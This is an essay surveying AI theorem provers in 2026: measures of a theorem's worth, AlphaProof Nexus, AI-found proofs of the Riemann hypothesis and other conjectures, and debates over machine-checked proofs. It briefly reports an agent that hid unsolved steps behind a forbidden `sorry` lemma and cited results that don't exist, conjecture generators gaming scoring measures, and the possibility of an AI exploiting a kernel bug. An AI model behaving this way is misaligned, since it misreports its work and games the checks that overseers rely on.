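The simplest measure of a theorem's worth is the number of later proofs that cite it. By this measure, Lemmas 1 to 4 each score 1 and Lemma 5 scores 0, even though Lemma 5 is the reason for having the other four.

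Compression is a more refined idea. Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin suggested in 2024 that a good body of theorems is short but puts a great many other provable statements within a few steps. A crude version of this counts the lines a theorem saves. Suppose its statement takes s lines and its proof p lines, and that k later proofs each cite it in one line. Without the theorem, each of those proofs would have to include the p lines, so the theorem saves

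k(p − 1) − (s + p)

lines. A theorem with a single citation always scores −(s + 1), however long its proof is. Let every statement take one line and the proof of Lemma 5 eight.

Suppose a system adds 100 theorems: for every n there is a prime larger than n + 1, a prime larger than n + 2, and so on up to n + 100. Each follows from Lemma 5 in one line.

| | Citations | Lines saved |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas 1 to 4 (each) | 1 | −2 |
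| Lemma 5 | 0 | −9 |
| Lemma 5 after the padding | 100 | 691 |

Lemma 5 deserves a high score, but it got one for a bad reason, and the same trick would give a high score to a lemma about blue numbers. Bengio and Malkin's idea is harder to cheat because it compares a library with everything provable, not just with what the system has written. However, no one can list everything provable. *Compression is all you need* (2026) proposes also giving credit to the results that highly compressed theorems depend on. This would raise the score of a lemma that people cite only once, while proving something important.

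Self-play provers reward conjectures that the prover can only just prove, so their measure is difficulty for the learner. Longer and longer multiplications would satisfy this measure indefinitely.

Real libraries don't maximize any of these scores. *Lean Census* (2026) found that 29% of mathlib's theorems are used only once, compared with 35% in Tau Ceti. By the toy formula, each of these theorems is a waste of lines, but people write them to make a long proof readable or because they expect someone to need them later. The census also found that the median number of theorems about a definition is 2 in mathlib and 5 in Tau Ceti. The higher median doesn't show that Tau Ceti's definitions are more useful, since an agent can write easy lemmas about anything.

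*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures how much of the possible shortening of proofs the writers achieved by turning repeated passages into lemmas. The figure is 73% for mathlib and 61% for research code written by people. OpenAI's proofs contain more repetition to begin with, and their figure is usually lower than mathlib's. This fits the sphere-packing team's complaint about repeated patterns in machine-written code. However, this percentage measures how tidy a proof is more than how interesting its theorem is, because a pointless theorem can have a perfectly compressed proof.

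### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff tested several measures against choices that mathematicians had made, some of which Mathlib records. Its file documentation lists 3,205 theorems as main results, curated lists such as Wiedijk's link to other theorems, and 1,684 theorems have a name in their comments. Gangloff compared pairs of theorems from the same field, one that people had singled out and one that they had not, and calculated how often each measure ranked the singled-out theorem higher, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

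| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in later proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Proof length divided by statement length | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Length of the chain of earlier results below it | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All measures available once the proof exists | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| A language model that reads the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
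| The previous two combined | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

Reuse was the weakest measure, and adding it to the others made no real difference. Mathematicians tended to single out theorems whose proofs were long relative to their statements and drew on a deep chain of results from several fields. Weights fitted to one field did no better than weights fitted to all of them, although Gangloff had expected tastes to differ between fields. Individual authors' tastes did differ, but these differences were small compared with what everyone shared.

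In one respect, this test was easier than judging conjectures invented by a system, because somebody had already considered every theorem in it worth adding to mathlib. Gangloff also ran a harder test, in which the measures had to pick each of 1,467 theorems out of a group of dull variants written by a language model, such as special cases, weaker versions and needless generalizations. The measures at first seemed to find the real theorem fairly often, but they were relying on the text before it in the file, which people had written with that theorem in mind. Without this clue, they picked the real theorem in 33% of the groups, compared with 21% for guessing. The measures are therefore much better at telling an important theorem from an ordinary lemma than at choosing the right version of a theorem.

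*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems are with ratings from two groups: people with some college mathematics and competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many models' ratings broadly matched the human ratings of which problems were interesting, but most models did not reproduce the distribution of those ratings. Neither group consisted of research mathematicians, so the result is only indirect evidence about judgements in research.

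### AlphaProof Nexus and its borrowed questions

In AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind described in May 2026, people supply the question and AI agents search for the proof. The user provides a Lean file with `sorry` in place of the proof and marks the parts that an agent may change. If the problem asks whether something is true, the answer can be one of those parts. Tsoukalas and colleagues built four agents:

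- *Basic.* Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro each work in a loop with Lean, independently of one another. If a session ends without a proof, the model leaves notes for the next one.
- *Basic with AlphaProof.* The model can also send gaps in its proof to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message.
- *Evolutionary.* The copies share a database of unfinished proofs. Lean can't rank these, since none is complete, so a cheaper model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The results become Elo ratings, as in chess, which help decide which attempt to develop next.
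- *Full.* This combines AlphaProof with the evolutionary search.

The full agent solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%), with up to 3,000 sessions allowed for each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of number sequences and their known or suspected properties.

One of the nine, Problem 125, had been open since 1996. It concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, such as 1, 3, 4 or 9, to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, such as 1, 4, 5 or 16. The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N for every large enough N. The agent proved that they do not, using the fact that some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4.

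The solved Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each, not counting the failed attempts. If all 353 attempts had cost $300 each, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The OEIS conjectures were cheaper. *OEIS Open* (2026) estimates an average cost of roughly $10 per proof.

The basic agent could solve the same nine problems, but the full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the six problems where the team compared them in detail. On the other four, the full agent cost about twice as much. AlphaProof on its own solved none. When the full agent failed, it had often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the problem and left a `sorry` there, even when its instructions forbade this. In other cases it relied on "known results" that didn't exist.

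Those success rates are already out of date. *OEIS Open* reports that by August, Claude Opus 4.8 could resolve 30% of the same 492 conjectures with at most $50 per conjecture, while GPT-5.5 could resolve 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%.

All of the systems were given their questions. Erdős and his collaborators had posed the first set, Thomas Bloom had collected them on a website, and contributors to the Formal Conjectures repository had stated 353 of them in Lean. The OEIS conjectures also already existed, and Gemini only translated them into Lean. The agent had to prove the first few terms of each sequence from its definition before it tried the conjecture, and people reviewed the results.

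People also sometimes had to clarify which question they meant. The agent solved a version of a problem from Ben Green's list for real-valued functions, but Green explained that the challenge was about complex-valued functions. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample, which the team stated in Lean and the agent proved correct.

This division of labour had a few exceptions. In one optimization problem, the team let the agent choose an algorithm's step sizes as well as find the proof, and it found a new choice that gave a better guarantee. Experiments with AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, helped the team formulate two new variants of a famous conjecture about reconstructing graphs, and the agent proved one of them. The agent also proved a conjecture that the program Graffiti had generated in 1996, although people had kept it in circulation for 30 years.

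### Who picked the targets in 2026?

Some of the Erdős problems Bloom copied out were ambiguous, so Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away the more obscure problems and leave a core of difficult, interesting ones. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", in some cases because somebody found an old solution.

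OpenAI chose from a wider range of problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems to obtain the 372 results it released in October, a rate of about 9%. OpenAI says 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. It did not explain in its announcement how it picked the 4,000.

One way to judge the targets is to compare them with a ranking of open problems. Leech and colleagues found 90 of the results on ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Language models compared the problems in pairs, using criteria such as how much a solution would matter, how central the problem was to its field and how famous it was. ProofAtlas warns that the list is not an expert consensus.

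djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, instead ranked problems by how often papers mention them. By this count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems fell in the six months before December. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. AI was therefore solving problems that mathematicians cared about, and not merely picking off obscure ones. But the number of mentions is a record of past human attention. A problem may get many because other theorems depend on it or because it is easy to explain, and a good question that nobody has asked gets none.

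The way people check answers also affects which problems they choose. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, includes only problems whose solutions a program can easily verify. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the mathematician Dan Romik points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have met this condition, but a proof would not. Romik also expected AI's breakthroughs over the following year to be short and to consist mainly of counterexamples and rare objects. That did not happen, and djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A formal proof assistant makes a long proof of a general theorem as checkable as a counterexample.

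Some mathematicians objected to AI companies choosing the targets at all. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, replied by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. The reply is fair in that mathematicians have never needed permission to prove a theorem, but it doesn't address who should choose when one company can attempt 4,000 problems at once.

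### A theorem nobody had asked for

In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at points on one vertical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

Sumner is not a mathematician and left the mathematical decisions to Claude, which tried 650 ideas without success. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, with little input from Sumner except encouragement. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that two subagents developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. They did not prove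 the hypothesis, but they did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. The proof combined recent work by four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri, and a Lean version passed comparator.

In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT said this was further evidence of AI doing interesting research instead of just solving the problems people feed it. Claude produced a theorem that Sumner had not asked for. But mathematicians had been trying to raise that percentage for decades, so Claude didn't have to work out that a higher one would be interesting.

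On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Since all the nontrivial zeros are on the line, the 67.2% bound from August no longer adds any information about them. If a theorem's value lay only in its statement, the August result would have lost all its value within fifteen weeks. But in October Avigad and colleagues had praised it for contributing to understanding and because other mathematicians had built on it. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, thought it brought a real new idea to a problem that needed one. A measure of a theorem's interest therefore has to take account of the ideas in its proof.

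### Definitions pay off later

Choosing a definition is harder to automate than choosing a theorem. Gangloff repeated the test on mathlib's definitions, 2,735 of which the documentation singles out as main definitions. Measures available when a definition was written ranked the main definition higher 60.9% of the time, and a language model did so 54.9% of the time. Later use was the best measure, at 67.7%, whereas for theorems it had done worse than the measures available at the start. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for their content and definitions for what they make possible.

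Kummer's work on Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1840s is a good example. If one adds suitable complex numbers to the integers, xᵖ + yᵖ splits into p factors. Their product is supposed to equal zᵖ, so if the factors have nothing in common, one would like to conclude that each is itself a pth power. This works for ordinary integers because each has only one factorization into primes. In larger number systems it can fail. Among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, 6 has two factorizations:

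6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5),

and none of these four factors splits any further.

Ernst Kummer solved this by introducing additional "ideal" factors that are not numbers in the system. In the example there are three, P, Q and R, with 2 = P², 3 = QR, 1 + √−5 = PQ and 1 − √−5 = PR. Both factorizations of 6 then become P²QR, which restores uniqueness. Kummer used this idea to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for all regular primes, the case that Anthropic's agents later took from an existing formalization. Ideals, the modern version of the concept, are now a standard part of introductory algebra.

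To find such a concept, a system would first have to detect that many separate proofs fail for the same reason. It would then have to search among possible new objects, not just among statements about the old ones. *Compression is all you need* identifies the effort of searching over definitions as a main obstacle to using compression as a guide. Finally, the system would need a reason to keep developing the concept before it became useful. The definition of an ideal and the proof that ideals factor uniquely make a library longer, so judged by line count they make it worse until later theorems use them. Gangloff proposes that a system keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. That seems sensible, although it only postpones the choice of which ones to try.

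Mathematicians do not seem to have taken up any recent AI-made definition as they did Kummer's, or even HR's refactorable numbers. The systems of 2026 had little chance to produce such a definition, since people mostly gave them questions that were already formulated, so their record is weak evidence about what they could do.

### Can a machine learn taste?

Tao argues that a problem's value depends on what mathematicians want from it. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for an October talk, Tao (2026) describes problem solving as a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. It was a good proxy while proofs were scarce, because solving a hard problem usually required some new insight. Tao thinks that blindly pursuing more solutions is harmful now that proofs are abundant. Avigad and colleagues similarly hold that knowledge isn't worth having until it contributes to our understanding. On this view, a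 system can't judge a theorem's worth from its statement and proof alone, because that worth also depends on the people who will use the theorem.

Gangloff's results support the opposite view, that mathematicians' past choices reveal enough of their taste for a machine to learn it. A model trained on mathlib's curated lists as they stood at one date typically ranked what people added over the next two and a half years above 87–89% of the unlisted theorems. The measures and the language model did no worse on papers that appeared after the models' release, so memory of famous papers doesn't explain the results. It was harder to predict which of a paper's results later authors would cite. The measures were right in 56.9% of comparisons and the language model in 59.1%, compared with 62.5% for a prediction based on the kind of result and whether the paper's own authors had put it in their introduction.

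The two positions are partly compatible, because a model that learns from mathematicians' choices indirectly learns their purposes. They differ on how far past choices can guide future ones. Bloom, commenting on Epoch AI's benchmark, thinks the importance of a solution may take years or decades to show, which is longer than any of these tests. Purposes can also change. A long proof was a sign of an interesting theorem when people had to write it, but may stop being one when an agent can write it overnight. Gangloff's model also ranked only theorems that already existed. Rewarding a system for high scores would push it toward statements that score well without being interesting, as happened when the self-play conjecturer joined conclusions with "or".

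Tao raises a more immediate concern. Mathematicians used to find promising problems partly by looking for those slightly beyond current methods, but AI has flattened the differences in difficulty between problems in many areas. Later in the September thread, Tao (2026) called the identification of a promising problem "the scarce and precious resource". Even a rumour that someone is working on one can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has time to develop. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep their best questions to themselves, which would also leave AI systems with fewer examples of good questions to learn from.

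## Does a checked proof still need people who understand it?

A proof accepted by Lean can establish a theorem even if nobody understands why the theorem is true. In 1979, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that this kind of certainty was worth much. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued against plans to prove computer programs correct by formal methods, basing their case on how mathematicians come to believe a theorem.

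In their view, publishing a proof is only the start. Colleagues read it and look for mistakes. If it survives, others simplify it, generalize it and use it in their own proofs, which would probably expose any remaining mistake. A formal verification of a program never earns this kind of confidence because it is so long and mechanical that nobody reads it. They also objected that programs keep changing and that it is hard to specify what a real program should do.

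A proof assistant's kernel checks every line of a proof and can do so again after every change, whereas human readers can miss errors. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history by a forensic psychiatrist who drafted it with Claude, recounts that Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma in one of his own important papers years after publication. Nobody had noticed, because mathematicians rarely check the technical arguments of an author they trust. Even with a kernel, people still have to choose the specification, and a successful check doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

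Two of the three, DeMillo and Lipton, returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released its 722 papers. They call the release "industrial pollution" and argue against machine-checked mathematics under three headings: specification, regress and utility.

### Specification

In Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had not thought of such shapes, and mathematicians took another hundred years to find a definition that excluded them. DeMillo and Lipton expect the same trouble with formal definitions. They predict that, for truly interesting theorems, the definitions will never be found free of faults and provers will always report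 failure.

The example is a weaker objection to Lean than it seems, because a definition that allowed picture frames would make the formula false, and nobody could prove it. The danger comes from definitions that make a theorem easier to prove.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity (2026)* describes the difficulty more generally. A machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if it has a formal version of the question, and then somebody has to check that version too. The process can end only when a person judges that some piece of formal text means what it should.

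That is right, but the judgement can be large or small. For the finite simple groups it covers about 5,600 lines of definitions. For the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November, mathlib's statement is essentially this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

Here ℂ is the set of complex numbers, ¬ means "not" and `s.re` is the real part of s. If the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the well-understood exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½.

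The zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to give it one. According to Fukui, Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the formal Riemann hypothesis depended on this value. If it had been 0, the formal statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, but the statement now excludes 1 anyway with the condition `s ≠ 1`.

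Andrew Sutherland also connected the result to versions of the hypothesis that don't mention zeros. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, is that for every n ≥ 1 the divisors of n add up to at most

H + e^H · ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

For n = 6, the divisors add up to 12 and the right-hand side is about 12.8. A reader who distrusts Lean's zeta function can check this statement instead. DeMillo and Lipton's prediction that interesting theorems would never pass therefore failed in the same month they made it, although their worry still applies to statements that need thousands of lines.

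### Regress

The second objection is that the proof checker itself must be checked. DeMillo and Lipton say that a mathematician who accepts one of OpenAI's verified papers has to trust the language model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They cite Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler can secretly insert malicious code into the programs it builds, so reading a program's source code is not enough to show that the program is safe.

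The model's reasoning doesn't belong on that list, because the kernel rejects a bad proof regardless of its source. DeMillo and Lipton also misread some of their evidence. In the Collatz case, an outdated version of nanoda failed because of a different bug, not because it shared blind spots with the official kernel, as they claim. The three retracted papers that Xena mentions had no Lean code, though DeMillo and Lipton treat OpenAI's withdrawn papers as a sign that the pipeline is fragile.

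Their worry about the compiler is more serious, and the checking of the Riemann proof shows how far people can reduce it. Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean on November 20. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after the following checks:

- Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same exported proof.
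- Volunteers put mathlib's statement in a separate file. Comparator and a similar function of con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.
- The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several outside checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof.

An attack like Thompson's would have had to corrupt several sets of programming tools in ways that all favoured this one proof. That is possible in principle, but a mistake by a human referee is much more likely.

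DeMillo and Lipton also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse," in which one false lemma in a central library would let people prove anything. This follows logically, but an improved kernel can quickly recheck the whole library from the axioms. An AI system might also exploit a kernel bug to avoid writing a proof, but Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen one try this without being asked to.

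### Utility

DeMillo and Lipton argue that even if the specification and the kernel are both perfect, an unreadable proof transmits a single bit, "verified" or "not verified". They say that if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from the proof, its utility is effectively zero.

Knowing only that a statement is true can be very useful. For example, a later version of Gary Miller's 1970s primality test decides whether a number n is prime by trying every base up to 2(ln n)², or about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number. Mathematicians could prove that this always gives the right answer only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's code also proves that hypothesis, so people can now use it as a theorem without reading the 17 million lines of code. DeMillo and Lipton reply to this sort of example that a conditional theorem stays valid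 whether or not its assumption is true. That is correct, but the theorem's conclusion might be false until somebody proves the assumption.

They have a stronger case about ideas. Alpöge guided Claude for months and began with the plan of adapting a method that Stepanov had used for a related problem. But when he released the code, he wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that the written version was 250,000 pages of AI-generated "slop", which Alpöge thought inappropriate to publish. Someone reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it. *Как машины научились доказывать теоремы и навсегда изменили математику*, by the Russian writer Губайловский, reports that *Nature* sees a new problem in the fact that people can now check a proof faster than they can understand it.

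Readers have started to catch up. Fukui lists what appeared in the first week:

- On November 25 somebody released a rewrite of 112,827 lines, about 150 times shorter than the original. Six kernels had accepted it by the next day.
- A 265-page guide explains the argument for the zeta function, but takes 13 of the steps it needs as given.
- AI agents wrote a commentary on the shorter version, which no human had refereed.
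- Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed an open collaboration, with a readable proof as one of its goals.

By late November people had read parts of the proof and had guides to it, but there was still no complete account for human readers. The Lean version helps them produce one, since they can shorten it drastically and find out the next day whether it still works.

A readable proof can also have problems. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis on the day of Alpöge's release. The draft was by Alessandro Masullo and had not been checked in Lean. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

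### A proof that experts did work through

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture went from a Lean certificate to a human explanation much faster. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial turns a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1, and its output varies a good deal, then flipping some single bit must noticeably change the output on average. The average of 1,000 bits is not a counterexample, even though no single bit matters much, because its output hardly varies; for random bits it is almost always between 0.45 and 0.55. As Swayne (2026) explains in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the conjecture implies that a quantum computer needs some special structure in its input to answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

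In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that a human solution he blogged about in 2019 turned out to be wrong. In 2026 David Turturean found a proof using a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence and an unreleased Anthropic model. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), the system then improved the proof twice, and every version passed Lean's check.

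The company gave the proof to four researchers who had earlier proved a special case. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) published their explanation, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, on November 7, the day after Swayne's report. They used Anthropic's public models to help them understand the proof. Their account is about 27 pages long and relates each of its four main steps to earlier work. They also accepted weaker numerical bounds than the original to make the ideas clearer, a choice a kernel can't make because it doesn't distinguish a proof's main ideas from its other steps.

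DeMillo and Lipton propose testing AI-made results by submitting an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and sending someone who can explain the proof and answer questions. Blanc and colleagues could presumably pass this test. But the contrast with the Riemann hypothesis is due in large part to size and luck. Blanc and colleagues' proof fits into 27 pages and went to four people who were already working on the problem, while the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on a large part of modern number theory.

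### What mathematicians ask of the laboratories

A week before OpenAI's October release, a group of mathematicians published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics (2026)*. Aaronson describes them as an advisory group to OpenAI whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. They would prefer that laboratories stop testing advanced problems on models nobody else can use. If a laboratory does obtain significant results, they want it to release them as soon as possible. When a mathematician fully understands a result, the usual route of preprint, journal and talks is enough. For results that nobody understands yet, they ask the laboratory to:

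- search the literature for related ideas and credit them
- have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper
- publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost
- formalize the proof as far as possible, with a challenge file for comparator
- explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones its models failed to solve
- pay for work on human understanding, through existing non-profit institutions that decide how to spend the money.

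More than 600 people answered the group's survey, and "a clear plurality", which can be less than half, supported the recommendations. The group describes the survey as a request for feedback from "the mathematical community", which doesn't specify how the respondents heard of it. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer such a request. The survey therefore shows that many mathematicians support the recommendations, but not what share of the profession does.

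Neither of the autumn's big releases met all the requests. OpenAI provided Lean code for fewer than half of its papers and didn't explain in its announcement how it had chosen the problems. Alpöge's release was fully formalized but had no readable paper. A paper written by a model may not help much. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that OpenAI's proof felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

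### Trusting Lean and learning to doubt

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Friedman describes a proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a skeptic who resists it. Lean does the skeptic's checking mechanically, but a person who takes the skeptic's role comes to understand why the claim is true. For instance, someone who tries and fails to picture a straight line meeting a circle at three points will see why two is the limit.

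Mathematicians have always relied on authority, citing many theorems whose proofs they have not read. Lean's authority is unusually easy to test, because anyone can rerun the check. But rerunning it only confirms again that the proof is valid, without explaining why. Friedman's teachers challenged claims they already believed, presumably because students learn to doubt by answering objections.

People need that habit to judge a formal statement. Someone has to notice that an assumption can never hold, or that a definition of "prime" lets in 1, and formalizing by hand gives practice in this. Lee gives the definition of a group as an example. Textbooks usually ask for an inverse that works on both sides, but Lean's definition asks only for a left inverse, because the other half follows. If b is a left inverse of a, and c is a left inverse of b, then

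ab = (cb)(ab) = c(ba)b = cb = 1.

People learn which parts of a definition are necessary by having to write it themselves, so they may not learn this if an agent writes it for them.

In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathlib maintainer Filippo Nuccio argues that formalizing both deepens understanding and records it. He also observes that people discussing AI-made results often name PhD students and young colleagues as those most affected. Some training exists, such as the Lean community's 2026 bootcamp for mathlib reviewers and the classes Taylor's colleagues took in reading formal statements. But those colleagues were already research mathematicians, so we can infer little from their experience about students who might never write many proofs themselves. These sources report experiences and concerns, but none measures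 a loss of skill.

Others expect easier formalization to involve more people. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how proof checkers make it possible to divide work into small pieces. Taylor thinks any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can now verify their own papers. Buzzard, who introduced Taylor's post, would probably not have believed this in 2024.

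Fukui's own experience supports the hopeful view, because an outsider learned something about a proof even though AI agents wrote most of the code. Fukui had never written any Lean when a journal's reviewer suggested formalizing a long paper, which claimed that no 3 × 3 magic square (a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum) consists of nine different square numbers. After some months, one step failed Lean's check unless Fukui added an assumption. The paper had argued that certain polynomials were not squares and assumed that their values could never be squares either. That does not follow, because t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square. Lean only forced Fukui to write the assumption down, and Fukui then had to recognize that the paper contained no proof of it.

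That is one person's account. Newcomers may also lose a way into this work. In the Freiman–Ruzsa project, people from other fields could start by proving one small lemma, the kind of task that agents now do overnight. Researchers could test whether this matters with the game that Liehr's group used for practice, in which players work out which of two Lean statements is faulty. They could give it to students who had formalized proofs by hand and to similar students who had left the work to agents, then compare how many faults each group found.
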